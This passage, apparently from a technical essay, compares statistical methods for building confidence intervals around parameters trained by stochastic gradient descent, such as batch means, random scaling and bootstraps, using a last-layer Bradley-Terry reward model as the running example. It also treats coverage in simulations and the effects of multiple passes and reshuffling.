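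The estimator is valid because the iterates converge to θ*, so nearly all the terms come from points close to θ*. Chen and colleagues prove that, if the second derivatives change smoothly, the expected error in the estimated sandwich shrinks at least as fast as n^(−a/2), where a is the exponent of the step-size schedule γ_t = γ₀t^(−a). In the proof, they raise any very small eigenvalue of Ĥ to a fixed floor so that the inverse exists. They didn't need the floor in their simulations, so there is almost nothing to tune.

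Both matrices are as large as H, so the method suits a model in which only the last layer is trained, but not one in which every layer is trainable.

The early iterates also distort the averages. In the one-feature model, suppose the pass covers 10,000 comparisons in minibatches of 32, with a constant step of 0.1 and a start at zero. The curvature is higher near zero than at the target, so Ĥ is about 0.201 instead of 0.1875, and the standard error is 0.0218 instead of 0.0231. For the rare feature, the plug-in standard error is about 0.20, reasonably close to the correct 0.231, so a developer would see that the data contain little information about this parameter. But the parameter has barely left zero by the end of the pass, and the interval runs from roughly −0.35 to 0.43, while the target is 1.10. Even with the correct standard error, the interval would miss the target, because the average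 is too close to zero.

### Batch means

A laboratory can also estimate the long-run variance from the iterates alone. The batch-means method cuts the path into M stretches of consecutive iterates, called batches (these have nothing to do with minibatches), and compares their means. If batch k has n_k iterates with mean θ̄_k, the estimate for one parameter is

(1/M) Σ n_k(θ̄_k − θ̄)².

The correlation between two iterates decays exponentially with the distance between them. The means of long batches are therefore nearly independent, and the variance of each is about the long-run variance divided by the batch length n_k.

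As the step size shrinks, iterates take longer to lose their dependence on earlier ones, so Chen and colleagues make each batch longer than the last. They end batch k at iterate ((k + 1)N)^(1/(1−a)), which gives every batch about the same total step size, and they discard the first batch as a warm-up. With 100,000 updates, a = 0.501 and 18 batches after the warm-up, the warm-up has about 270 iterates, the next batch about 820, and the last over 10,000.

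The method requires no second derivatives and works with existing training code. It stores a few running totals per parameter. For a single score gap dᵀθ, it needs only a few running totals of dᵀθ_t, so a laboratory that knows in advance which gaps it needs can track them with almost no extra memory or computation.

This method converges slowly and requires choosing M. Chen and colleagues' bound on the expected error shrinks like n^(−(1−a)/4). When a is just above 1/2, this is about n^(−1/8), so halving the bound takes 256 times as much data, compared with 16 times for the plug-in bound.

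Short batches give standard errors that are too small. For the common feature, the correlation between iterates takes about 53 updates to fall by a factor of e. If a developer cuts one pass of 312 updates into ten equal batches of 31, the estimated variance averages only 18% of the right value, even if the iterates start in their stable pattern. A standard error that should be 0.0231 then comes out at about 0.010. With a million comparisons and thirty batches of about 1,040 updates, the variance estimate averages 95% of the right value.

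### Random scaling

Lee, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Robust Online Inference with Stochastic Gradient Descent via Random Scaling*, avoid choosing a batch size by giving up on estimating the variance. For one parameter, they compute

V_T = (1/T²) Σ_{s=1}^{T} [Σ_{t=1}^{s} (θ_t − θ̄_T)]²

and use the interval θ̄_T ± 6.747√(V_T/T).

The expression in square brackets is a running total of the deviations from the average, which starts near zero and returns to zero at the end of the run. Lee and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the running total of θ_t − θ*, divided by √T, behaves like Brownian motion (a random walk with infinitely small steps) multiplied by the square root of the long-run variance. Both the error √T(θ̄_T − θ*) and √V_T contain this unknown multiplier, so it cancels when one is divided by the other.

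As T grows, V_T tends to the long-run variance times a random number with mean 1/6, and a longer run doesn't make that number less random. The ratio of the error to √V_T therefore has a known distribution that isn't normal. Because √V_T is typically small and sometimes very small, 95% coverage requires a multiplier of 6.747, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution.

For one parameter, the method needs only the running average and two other running totals. In Lee and colleagues' tests on 100,000 observations, updating the full matrix for 200 parameters took 170 seconds, while tracking one parameter in an 800-parameter model took under 12 seconds. The intervals are wider than plug-in intervals, by about a quarter in their logistic regressions with 5 to 200 parameters.

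### The multiplier bootstrap

In 2018, Fang, Xu and Yang proposed training B extra copies of the model alongside the original. Every copy sees the same comparisons in the same order, but multiplies each gradient by its own random weight, with mean 1 and variance 1:

θ_t^(b) = θ_{t−1}^(b) − γ_t w_t^(b) ∇ℓ_t(θ_{t−1}^(b)).

The standard error is the standard deviation of the copies' averages around the original average.

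The argument uses the same expansion as the Polyak-Ruppert theorem. Apart from terms that vanish, the error of the original average is −H⁻¹ times the average of the gradient noise ξ_t. The error of a copy is −H⁻¹ times the average of w_tξ_t. The gap between the copy and the original is then −H⁻¹ times the average of (w_t − 1)ξ_t. With the data fixed, only the weights are random, so this gap has covariance

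H⁻¹[(1/n) Σ ξ_tξ_tᵀ]H⁻¹/n,

which approaches H⁻¹SH⁻¹/n. The copies vary around the original average as the average itself varies around θ*.

*Cheap Bootstrap for Fast Uncertainty Quantification of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lam and Wang, 2026) reports that Fang and colleagues used 200 copies for linear regressions with 10 or 20 parameters. For a last-layer reward model, that many copies require little extra computation, because the language model computes each comparison's features once and all the copies share them. Two hundred copies of 4,096 weights, together with their averages, come to 1.6 million numbers, far fewer than the 34 million or so in the two plug-in matrices. If all 6 billion parameters are trainable, though, the copies alone have 1.2 trillion parameters, and every comparison requires 200 extra gradient computations through the whole network.

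Sheshukova and colleagues prove what they believe is the first bound on the method's accuracy at a finite sample size. They compare the distribution of the copies around θ̄ with the distribution of θ̄ around θ*. Apart from logarithmic factors, the largest difference between the two probabilities of any convex region shrinks like n^(−(a−1/2)), which approaches 1/√n as a approaches 1. This can be faster than the n^(−1/4) rate for the normal approximation with the sandwich covariance, because the covariance of θ̄ at finite n differs from its limit, and the difference shrinks slowly when a is near 1. A plug-in method estimates that limit, whereas the spread of the copies reflects the finite-n covariance because they follow the same step-size schedule as the original.

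In the one-feature example, the spread of the copies would therefore be roughly 0.020, the value for so short a pass, instead of the limiting 0.0231. But the copies also share the original's starting point and its offset of about 0.16, so their spread does not reveal the offset.

The bound weakens quickly as the number of parameters d grows. One of its terms scales as d²/√n, which is below 1 only if n exceeds d⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 4,096 features, d⁴ is 2.8 × 10¹⁴ comparisons. An interval for a single score gap may still be accurate with fewer comparisons, because the bound covers all convex regions of the full parameter space at once. *Statistical Inference for Linear Functionals of Online Least-squares SGD* (2025) treats single linear combinations of parameters, where the number of steps only has to grow faster than d^(1+δ), for a small positive δ. However, that work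 covers linear regression, whose gradient is linear in the parameters, unlike the gradient of the logistic loss.

### A width set by the learning rate

Lam and Wang also describe a 2023 method by Chee and co-authors that sets the width of the interval from the initial learning rate. A calculation with one parameter shows how this can work. Let the step size be γ₁/t, use one comparison per update, and suppose the Bradley-Terry model is correct, so that S = H. The variance of the last iterate then approaches c/n, where

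c = γ₁²H/(2γ₁H − 1).

If γ₁ is at least 1/H, then c is at most γ₁, so the interval θ_n ± 1.96√(γ₁/n) is wide enough. Its width can be computed without any information from the path.

It is hard to know whether γ₁ is large enough. With many parameters, γ₁ must be at least the reciprocal of the smallest curvature in any direction, and Lam and Wang note that the method's performance depends on how well the developer can estimate such a reciprocal. The common feature requires γ₁ of at least 5.33, and the rare one at least 533. If both share γ₁ = 533, each interval extends 0.45 either side of its estimate, which is right for the rare feature but ten times too wide for the common one. The large steps also raise the standard deviation of the common feature's estimate from 0.023 to 0.16. If both share γ₁ = 5.33, the rare feature's parameter moves on average only about a tenth of the way to its target,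 and its interval is one tenth of the proper width.

The calculation also relies on S = H. When people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, S can exceed H, and the interval may then be too narrow even with a suitable γ₁.

### Splitting the data or running a few copies

*Uncertainty Quantification for Online Learning and Stochastic Approximation* (Su and Zhu, 2018) introduced HiGrad, which turns the run into a tree. In one recommended layout, training uses a seventh of the data and then splits into two threads. Each thread uses its own seventh and splits again, and each of the four resulting threads uses one of the remaining four sevenths. Every path from the root to a tip therefore covers three sevenths of the data.

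Two paths that separate at the last split share two thirds of their data, and two that separate at the first split share one third. The correlations between the four estimates are therefore known in advance, and only their common variance is unknown. HiGrad accounts for these correlations and forms an interval from Student's t distribution, as one would for the mean of a small sample. It takes no more gradient computations than an ordinary run, but each path is shorter than that run, and the developer has to choose the shape of the tree.

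Lam and Wang also use perturbed copies, but far fewer of them. Their online version of the cheap bootstrap trains the original and B copies with random weights, where B can be 3. The interval is θ̄ ± t_B s, where s² is the average squared distance of the copies from the original and t_B is the critical value of Student's t with B degrees of freedom. A conventional bootstrap needs many copies to estimate a whole distribution, or at least its variance, accurately. The cheap bootstrap relies only on the fact that, in large samples, the original's error and each copy's deviation from the original are independent draws from the same normal distribution. The error divided by s therefore follows a t distribution for any B, even 1.

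The intervals widen as the number of copies, B, falls. On average, they are 49.6% wider than normal intervals at B = 3 and 10.9% wider at B = 10. But the method is fast. In a linear regression with 1,000 parameters and 100,000 observations, the online version took 5 seconds with three copies, while a conventional bootstrap with 100 copies took 77 seconds. Lam and Wang also offer an offline version, which resamples the stored data and retrains from scratch B times.

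Carter and Kuchibhotla (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Online Algorithms*, avoid variance estimation by using a procedure called HulC. HulC, described in *Generalized Asymptotic Limit Theory and Inference for Isotonic Regression* (2023), splits the data into a small fixed number of parts and computes a separate estimate on each. For a single parameter, the interval runs from the smallest estimate to the largest, so it misses the true value only when all the estimates are too high or all are too low. If each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the probability of a miss is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25% with five parts and 3.125% with six. Using five parts 60% of the time and six parts 40% of the time makes the probability exactly 5%. For normally distributed estimates, the interval is on average about 43% wider than one based on the true standard error.

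This procedure requires only that the errors be balanced around zero, and a poor starting point upsets that balance. Splitting the one-feature example's 10,000 comparisons into five parts leaves about 62 updates per part. If each run started from zero, all five averages would be near 0.5, far below the target of 1.10, so the interval would almost never contain the target. Carter and Kuchibhotla warn that stochastic gradient descent is highly sensitive to its tuning parameters in practice, and they report that they found no simple remedy.

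Only the plug-in, batch-means, random-scaling and learning-rate methods work from one full-length run with nothing else to train. The multiplier bootstrap and the online cheap bootstrap make one pass over the data but train several models. HiGrad and HulC also make one pass, but they replace the full-length run with shorter ones. The offline cheap bootstrap retrains on stored data, so it needs more than one pass and more than one run.

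### Coverage in logistic regression

The last-layer reward model is a logistic regression, so simulations of logistic regression are the closest available test. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 100,000 observations in each setting, with independent normal features and coefficients spaced evenly from 0 to 1. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for the first coefficient when the step size is 0.5t^(−a). The batch-means column uses a later version of the method that has overlapping batches and can update its estimate continuously.

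| Parameters | Exponent a | Plug-in | Batch means | Random scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.505 | 95.3% | 82.4% | 93.0% |
| 5 | 0.667 | 94.5% | 61.4% | 87.9% |
| 20 | 0.505 | 94.6% | 77.2% | 92.9% |
| 20 | 0.667 | 93.2% | 54.9% | 84.6% |
| 200 | 0.505 | 94.4% | 64.4% | 91.9% |
| 200 | 0.667 | 56.7% | 33.4% | 88.3% |

The step-size schedule has a large effect here, even though the limiting covariance does not depend on it. The steps over the whole pass add up to about 300 at a = 0.505 but only about 68 at a = 0.667, so the parameters can move much less far toward their targets. With 200 parameters, the average length of the plug-in intervals also fell from 0.053 to 0.038 at the larger a, probably because the coefficients were still too small. Predicted probabilities would then be too close to one half, where the curvature is higher, and the estimated standard errors would be too low.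 Doubling the initial step size at a = 0.505 raised the coverage of random scaling to about 94% in all three dimensions.

Coverage improved slowly as the sample grew. With 200 parameters and a = 0.505, increasing the sample from 25,000 to 100,000 raised plug-in coverage from 90.4% to 94.4% and batch-means coverage from 53.4% to 64.4%.

The effect of dimension is harder to interpret because the simulated problem becomes more extreme as coefficients are added. The log-odds have a standard deviation of about 1.4 with 5 parameters and about 8.2 with 200, so most outcomes in the larger problem are nearly certain and provide little information. This probably explains some of the fall in coverage, and a reward model with 200 features and closer comparisons might do better. However, the first coefficient is a favourable one to report because its true value appears to be zero, which is also where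 training starts. Lee and colleagues say that other coefficients gave similar results.

Chen and colleagues found much better coverage for batch means in a similar experiment, using the growing batches described above. They simulated 500 datasets of 100,000 observations each, with a = 0.501, and averaged coverage over all the coefficients. With independent features, batch-means coverage was 90.1% for 5 parameters and 90.5% for 200, compared with 95.0% and 94.5% for the plug-in method.

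They also computed intervals with the true limiting covariance, centred on the same averages as the batch-means intervals. These covered the true value only 91.5% of the time for 5 parameters and 92.1% for 200, so better variance estimation alone would not have brought the batch-means intervals to 95%. Most of their shortfall in that experiment arose because the average had not yet reached its limiting distribution. The estimated variance accounted for only one or two percentage points.

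Lam and Wang disagree with both earlier papers about the plug-in method. In their linear and logistic regressions with 5, 20 and 200 parameters, plug-in and batch means consistently underperformed, and plug-in coverage dropped sharply as the number of parameters grew. Random scaling and HiGrad failed in some of the logistic regressions with 200 parameters, HiGrad because its threads were too short to converge. Lam and Wang's own methods typically had coverage of 94% to 96%. However, they tuned the initial step size for each method and reported the value that gave the most accurate coverage, which a laboratory can't do with real data.

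These simulations don't show which ranking would hold for a reward model, but the methods that carry copies of the model have performed more consistently. Sheshukova and colleagues tested the multiplier bootstrap on logistic regression with 5 parameters, 256 copies and 1,024 simulated runs. For samples of 10,000 to 50,000, nominal 95% intervals based on the copies' standard deviation covered between 95.2% and 96.2%. At 50,000, a batch-means estimator with overlapping batches covered 92.1%, even with the batch size that gave the best coverage. The gap was wider at lower nominal levels. At a nominal 90%, the corresponding bootstrap intervals covered 91.3% and batch means covered 85.6%. At a nominal 80%, they covered 81.5% and 74.3%, respectively.

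The most demanding setting in Lee and colleagues' experiments had 125 observations per parameter. A last-layer model with 4,096 features, fitted to 33,000 independent comparisons, would have about eight, so we cannot confidently extend any of these coverage figures to it.

### Intervals for many parameters at once

If each of 20 parameters has a 95% interval, the chance that all 20 intervals contain their targets can be lower than 95%. With independent errors, it would be 36%, and for 50 parameters it would be 8%. This matters when a developer looks through many of a reward model's weights or score gaps and picks out the ones that seem significant.

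Earlier methods built a joint confidence region by inverting the covariance matrix of the batch means, which is invertible only when there are more batches than parameters. In *Scalable Statistical Inference in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Singh and Shukla (2026) avoid the inversion by dividing the SGD iterates into M equal batches and computing a separate t statistic for each parameter. They prove that each statistic approaches Student's t distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom, for any fixed M of at least 2 and any fixed number of parameters.

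To cover all the parameters together, the intervals use a larger critical value than usual. One version finds this value by multiplying each batch's deviation from the overall mean by a random weight, recomputing the statistics, and recording the largest in absolute value. After many repetitions, the 95th percentile of these maxima becomes the critical value for every interval. Every parameter in a batch gets the same weight, so the procedure preserves the correlations between parameters. Another version simulates the maxima from a multivariate t distribution with the estimated correlations.

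Singh and Shukla also correct the downward bias that comes from short batches. They use 2Σ̂_{2b} − Σ̂_b, where Σ̂_b is the variance estimate from batches of length b. In the one-feature example, the estimate from long batches is too low by a fraction of roughly 53/b. Doubling the batch length halves that shortfall, so subtracting Σ̂_b from 2Σ̂_{2b} cancels it. The correction doesn't work for batches as short as 31 updates, because the 53/b approximation fails there.

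Their simulations cover 20, 30 and 50 parameters and samples of 10,000 to 500,000, with 5,000 repetitions. Some settings have fewer batches than parameters (10 for 20 parameters and 25 for 50), where the older joint method can't be computed. Normal random weights did slightly better than random signs. A Bonferroni correction, which splits the permitted 5% error equally among the parameters, also performed satisfactorily when the features were independent. All the simulations use linear models, so they don't test the nonlinearity of the Bradley-Terry loss or the slow learning of nearly certain comparisons.

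### Gradients with infinite variance

If rare gradients are large enough to make the gradient variance infinite, neither S nor the sandwich exists. The running average Ŝ keeps growing as larger gradients arrive, and the average of the iterates converges more slowly than 1/√n. For noise whose tail probabilities fall like x^(−κ), with κ between 1 and 2, an average of n independent draws has a typical error of order n^(1/κ−1). At κ = 1.5 this is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times when the variance is finite.

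*Statistical Inference for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a confidence region for this case. Alongside the main run, its algorithm trains auxiliary runs on successive blocks of about n^r observations, with r between 0 and 1. It also sums the products of the gradients with themselves and uses the sum to put the error on a common scale. The region has the right coverage in the limit whether the variance is finite or infinite, and the user doesn't have to know which. However, the user has to choose the block length, and the auxiliary runs make the method require more than a single training run.

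A last-layer reward model is unlikely to have infinite gradient variance. Its gradient is −(1 − p_t)Δφ_t, and 1 − p_t can't exceed 1, so the variance is infinite only if the feature differences have infinite variance. Language models usually normalise the activations that feed the last layer, which keeps the features bounded. An annotator's mistaken choice can produce a large loss, but the gradient's size can't exceed that of the feature difference. A finite but uneven gradient, like that of the rare feature, is a more realistic problem.

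### The methods compared

Here D is the number of parameters that need an interval. "Tuning" means choices beyond the step-size schedule, except in the learning-rate method, where it also includes the step size because the step size sets the interval's width.

| Method | Extra memory | Tuning | Extra copies | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in sandwich | Two matrices over all parameters | Optional eigenvalue floor | None | Requires second derivatives; too narrow if parameters are still far from their targets |
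| Growing batch means | A few numbers per parameter | Number of batches | None | Slow to converge; often undercovers |
| Equal batches with t intervals | M means per parameter | Number of batches | None | Batches must outlast the correlation between iterates |
| Random scaling | Three numbers per parameter, or D × D for joint tests | None | None | Wider intervals; undercovers when steps shrink quickly |
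| Learning-rate width | None | Initial step size | None | Requires a bound on the smallest curvature; assumes a correct model |
| Multiplier bootstrap | B models and their averages | Number of copies and weights | About 200 | Cost; all copies share the starting offset |
| Online cheap bootstrap | B models and their averages | Number of copies | 3 to 10 | Intervals about 50% wider with three copies |
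| Offline cheap bootstrap | The stored dataset | Number of reruns | 3 to 10 full reruns | Not a one-pass method |
| HiGrad | One model and average per thread | Shape of the tree | Several shorter threads | Short threads may not converge |
| HulC | One estimate per part | None | Five or six short runs | Fails if all runs err on the same side |
| Infinite-variance method | Auxiliary run and gradient products | Block length and test function | One auxiliary run at a time | Short blocks may not converge |

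## What changes when minibatches are redrawn from one fixed dataset?

A laboratory with a few tens of thousands of comparisons may train on them several times. The iterates then settle around the full-sample fit θ̂_n instead of θ*, because every minibatch comes from the same n comparisons. Their scatter reflects only how far the average θ̄_T is from θ̂_n, but a standard error for θ* must also account for how far θ̂_n is from θ*.

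The theory is simplest when each update draws its m comparisons from the dataset independently and with replacement. The dataset then takes the place of the population, and its average loss is minimized at θ̂_n, so the Polyak-Ruppert theorem applies with θ̂_n in place of θ*. For a given dataset, the covariance of θ̄_T around θ̂_n is therefore about Σ/(mT), where Σ = H⁻¹SH⁻¹ is the sandwich covariance.

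### Two independent errors

The error of θ̄_T is again the sum of an algorithmic part, θ̄_T − θ̂_n, and a sampling part, θ̂_n − θ*. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SLIM*, analyse this split for the generalized method of moments, an econometric technique that chooses parameters to bring certain averages as close to zero as possible. In *SAUSS*, Lee and colleagues adapt the argument to models fitted by maximum likelihood, as Bradley-Terry reward models are. Their theorem concerns the pair

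√n(θ̂_n − θ*) and √T(θ̄_T − θ̂_n).

As n and T grow, at any relative rate, the two approach independent normal distributions with mean zero. The first has covariance Σ, and the second has covariance Σ/m if the software computes each gradient exactly.

The independence holds even though both errors depend on the same comparisons. The proof keeps the dataset fixed and shows that the algorithmic error, scaled by √T, approaches a normal distribution. This limit is the same for nearly every large dataset, because the dataset's curvature and gradient covariance approach H and S. So even if a dataset happens to make θ̂_n too high, θ̄_T is no more likely to land above θ̂_n than below it.

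Independent errors have variances that add, so

Cov(θ̄_T) ≈ Σ/n + Σ/(mT) = (Σ/n)(1 + 1/P),

where P = mT/n is the expected number of passes. The algorithmic part is 1/P of the sampling part in every direction, for well-determined and poorly determined parameters alike.

Counting how often training uses each comparison leads to the same formula. Let K_i be the number of times comparison i comes up and g_i its gradient at θ*. By the expansion behind the Polyak-Ruppert theorem,

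θ̄_T − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹ × (1/(mT)) Σ K_i g_i.

Each K_i has mean P and variance of about P, so the average of K_i² is about P² + P. The g_i are independent with mean zero and covariance S, so the sum has covariance of about n(P² + P)S. Dividing by (mT)² = n²P² leaves (S/n)(1 + 1/P). The P² term produces the sampling uncertainty, and the P term comes entirely from chance variation in the counts.

At one expected pass, about 37% of the comparisons are never drawn and 26% are drawn more than once. The total variance is then 2Σ/n, the same as if the laboratory had collected half as many comparisons and used each once. At ten passes, the 10,000 comparisons in the one-feature example give the same variance as about 9,100 comparisons used once each.

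The models that Lee and colleagues study need a third term because their gradients involve integrals that the software estimates by random simulation, which adds noise. A reward model has no such term because the Bradley-Terry loss has an exact formula for its gradient.

### Two intervals that are too narrow

Suppose a developer applies batch means, or another method for a single pass of fresh data, to the path of a multi-pass run without any change. For one parameter, the resulting standard error is √(Σ/(mT)), which covers only the algorithmic part. The actual standard deviation of θ̄_T around θ* is √(P + 1) times larger. The interval therefore contains θ* with the probability that a standard normal variable lies within 1.96/√(P + 1) of zero, so

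coverage = 2Φ(1.96/√(P + 1)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Coverage gets worse with more training, because the interval shrinks to nothing around θ̂_n while θ* stays where it is.

Another developer might compute the sandwich from all n comparisons at the end of training, divide it by n, and treat θ̄_T as the exact fit. The resulting 95% interval accounts only for the sampling part of the variance, so it is too narrow when there are few passes. Its coverage is 2Φ(1.96√(P/(P + 1))) − 1, which approaches 95% as the number of passes P grows.

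The table gives the large-sample values for the common feature, with n = 10,000.

| Expected passes | Algorithmic standard error | Sampling standard error | Total standard error | Coverage, iterates alone | Coverage, sampling part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0231 | 0.0231 | 0.0327 | 83% | 83% |
| 3 | 0.0133 | 0.0231 | 0.0267 | 67% | 91% |
| 10 | 0.0073 | 0.0231 | 0.0242 | 45% | 94% |
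| 100 | 0.0023 | 0.0231 | 0.0232 | 15% | 95% |

After 100 passes, the iterates-only interval extends 0.0045 on either side of the estimate, so a developer relying on it would report a score gap to two decimal places when the data barely support one decimal place. By then, the sampling-only interval is nearly right.

Lee and colleagues suggest choosing the run length in advance so that the algorithmic variance is at most 5% of the sampling variance. At that limit, it raises the standard error by about 2.5%. With exact gradients this takes 20 passes. For a last-layer model, 20 passes take little compute because the laboratory can compute the features once and store them. For a network with every layer trainable, they would take 20 times the compute of the usual single pass and probably cause overfitting.

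### Rescaling the long-run variance

The iterates-only interval is easy to repair, because the path contains the right matrix with the wrong multiplier. A long-run variance estimate from the iterates approaches Σ/m, and the covariance of θ̄_T is Σ(1/n + 1/(mT)). So the developer should multiply the estimate by

m(1/n + 1/(mT))

instead of the usual 1/T. In the one-feature example with ten passes, the long-run variance is 0.167 and the multiplier is 32 × (0.0001 + 0.00001) = 0.00352. The product is 0.000587, and its square root is the total standard error of 0.0242.

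Random scaling takes the same correction. Its interval becomes θ̄_T ± 6.747√((1/T + m/n)V_T), where V_T measures the path's movement as in the one-pass version. The multiplier 6.747 still applies because V_T depends only on how the path moves around its own average, and in the limit this movement is independent of both the average's error and the sampling error. Adding the sampling error therefore changes the scale of the ratio of total error to √V_T, but not the shape of its distribution.

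With simulated gradients, the corrected interval is wider than necessary. Simulation noise scatters the iterates but doesn't affect θ̂_n, so multiplying the long-run variance by m/n overstates the sampling part. *SLIM* has a similar excess because each update multiplies averages from two separate minibatches, and only one of the two sources of noise has a counterpart in the sampling error. The excess can be large. In an application to the first jobs of 4.8 million college graduates, Chen and colleagues attribute about half of the estimated variance of one coefficient to computation. In a reward model with exact gradients, the two parts are proportional in the limit, so the correction adds no excess width.

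More passes also make the long-run variance easier to estimate. At γ = 0.1, ten passes contain about 30 effectively independent draws of the common feature, compared with about three in a single pass. For the rare feature, even 100 passes contain only about three.

The correction relies on several conditions:

- **Independent draws with replacement.** Each update must draw its minibatch without regard to earlier ones. The comparisons in the file must also be independent draws from the population.
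- **An invertible H.** Besides this condition from the one-pass theory, the file must determine a unique θ̂_n near θ*. Suppose a feature separates the responses in only five comparisons, and the response with it wins 75% of the time in the population. There is a 24% chance that it wins all five. The loss then has no minimum at any finite value of that parameter, and the parameter keeps rising with every pass.
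- **Convergence in every direction of interest.** Starting from zero at γ = 0.1, the rare feature's parameter reaches only about 0.55 after ten passes, half its target. After 100 passes the remaining shortfall is below 1%. Lee and colleagues note that their rule for choosing the run length doesn't control this kind of error.

The theorem in *SAUSS* is also local. It doesn't require a convex loss, so training must begin from a consistent preliminary estimate, and the iterates have some chance of leaving the neighbourhood of θ̂_n. That chance bounds the error in the interval's coverage, and a smaller initial step reduces it. Chen and colleagues don't need a preliminary estimate. They assume instead that the gradient doesn't vanish far from the minimum, and they limit how fast the number of updates can grow relative to n. With a step-size exponent of 0.501, the number of updates must grow more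 slowly than roughly n².

### Coverage over repeated passes

Lee and colleagues tested the variance formula on simulated data from a multinomial probit model. Each simulated person had normally distributed utilities for four options and chose the option with the highest utility. Every run made 1.28 million updates with minibatches of 10. The datasets ranged from 2,000 to 2 million observations, so the expected number of passes through the data fell from 6,400 to 6.4. They repeated each setting 1,000 times. At the largest sample size, they also continued the runs to 5.12 million updates.

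The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for a ratio of two coefficients and for one of those coefficients alone. The full interval includes the sampling, minibatch and simulation parts.

| Observations | Expected passes | Ratio, full | Ratio, sampling only | Coefficient, full | Coefficient, sampling only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6,400 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 96.2% | 96.1% |
| 20,000 | 640 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
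| 200,000 | 64 | 95.9% | 95.7% | 94.2% | 89.5% |
| 2 million | 6.4 | 95.8% | 92.2% | 94.9% | 59.5% |
| 2 million | 25.6 | 96.0% | 94.9% | 95.9% | 83.7% |

The full interval did well, with coverage staying between 93.8% and 96.2% across all five quantities that Lee and colleagues examined. The sampling-only interval got worse as the dataset grew, because the sampling error shrank while the number of updates stayed fixed.

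The drop in coverage to 59.5% mostly reflects simulation noise, which made up 78% of the coefficient's variance, compared with 3% for minibatch noise. If sampling accounts for a share s of the variance, the sampling-only interval should have coverage 2Φ(1.96√s) − 1. At 6.4 passes, s was 19.3% for the coefficient and 78.1% for the ratio, so the formula gives 61% and 92%, close to the observed 59.5% and 92.2%. With exact gradients, it gives 93% at 6.4 passes. Ignoring the algorithmic part for a reward model trained that long would therefore reduce coverage by only about two percentage points.

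The full intervals in these experiments use plug-in estimates of the matrices at the end of training, so they support the variance formula but don't test the rescaled long-run variance. Rescaling also can't fix a poor estimate. In a companion experiment on a single pass over fresh data, random-scaling intervals covered the same coefficient 70.4% of the time with 320,000 observations and 90.4% with 10.24 million.

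### Shuffling without replacement

Optimisers in practice typically use random reshuffling instead of sampling minibatches independently, according to Shaw and Whalley (2025) in *Random Reshuffling for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*. The algorithm shuffles the dataset, splits it into R = n/m minibatches, uses each one once, and shuffles again for the next pass. This is faster because of how computers read and cache memory.

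Shuffling the dataset for a whole pass has a much larger effect than only avoiding repeats within a minibatch. If each minibatch contains m different comparisons, drawn afresh from all n in the dataset, *Quantifying the mini-batching error in Bayesian inference for Adaptive Langevin dynamics* (2021) implies that the gradient variance is (n − m)/(n − 1) times what it would be with repeats allowed. For minibatches of 32 from 10,000 comparisons, the reduction is 0.3%.

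When the algorithm shuffles whole passes, every K_i equals P, so the counts no longer vary by chance and the extra term in the variance disappears. The algorithmic variance is therefore no longer 1/P of the sampling variance. Equivalently, the gradients at θ̂_n sum to zero over each pass, so if the early minibatches push a parameter too high, the later ones must push it back by the same amount.

The one-feature model shows the cancellation exactly. Adding up the updates over one shuffled pass gives

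average of σ(θ_t) over the pass = win rate in the file + (θ_start − θ_end)/(γR).

The order of the comparisons affects the average only through the gap between the first and last parameter values. Once the iterates are in their stable pattern, ten passes at γ = 0.1 give an algorithmic standard error of about 0.0008, compared with 0.0073 under independent sampling. As training continues, this error shrinks like 1/T instead of 1/√T.

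The cancellation improves the estimate but makes the rescaled interval too narrow. Suppose the developer takes ten shuffled passes and uses each as one batch in a batch-means estimate. The pass averages lie close together because they all come from the same comparisons, so the estimated long-run variance is only about 11% of Σ/m. After rescaling, the standard error is 0.0082 when it should be 0.0231, and the 95% interval covers θ* about 51% of the time. Doubling the batch length halves the variance estimate, even though longer batches are the usual remedy for correlated iterates.

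The proof also fails, because near the end of a shuffled pass the comparisons already used determine which ones remain, so the gradient noise no longer has mean zero given the past. Chen and colleagues include an optional warm start that reshuffles the data on each pass, but they use it only to find a starting value and state that their sampling assumption doesn't cover it.

A single shuffled pass avoids these problems. Independent comparisons in random order have the same distribution as a stream of fresh ones. Lee and colleagues point out that the one-pass theory therefore applies if the starting point doesn't depend on the same comparisons. The covariance is Σ/n, and the developer divides the long-run variance by T as usual. Using the with-replacement multiplier would double the variance and make the interval 41% too wide. This case probably matters most in practice, since developers most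 often train reward models for one pass.

With several shuffled passes at a constant step size, the last iterate can also end up much closer to θ̂_n. For a strongly convex loss with step size γ, Shaw and Whalley restate bounds on the mean squared distance that remains after long training: 2γσ²/μ for independent minibatches and γ²LRσ²/(2μ) for shuffled ones. Here σ² is the gradient noise at the minimum, μ and L are the smallest and largest curvatures, and R is the number of minibatches per pass. The shuffled bound is smaller only if γLR is below 4. For the common feature, with L = 0.25 and R about 312, γ must be below about 0.05.

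The linear approximation gives the actual improvement. At γ = 0.1, shuffling reduces the standard deviation of the iterates at the ends of passes from 0.0397 to 0.032. At γ = 0.01, shuffling reduces it from 0.0125 to about 0.002, so a developer who compares the models from the ends of successive passes would see almost no variation, although the sampling standard error is still 0.0231.

After several shuffled passes, the sampling-only interval is therefore the natural choice for a last-layer model. The developer computes H and S over the whole file at θ̄_T and divides the sandwich by n. This treats θ̄_T as equal to θ̂_n, which the developer can check by computing the average gradient over the file at θ̄_T, because the gradient is zero at θ̂_n. Lee and colleagues use average gradients as a diagnostic in their applications. Multiplying the average gradient by H⁻¹ gives the approximate distance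 between θ̄_T and θ̂_n. For example, if the response with the common feature wins exactly 75% of the comparisons in the file and training returns 1.110, the average gradient is 0.0021 and the distance is about 0.011. That is half a standard error, so the developer should train for longer before relying on the interval.

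## Can resampled minibatches replace the bootstrap?

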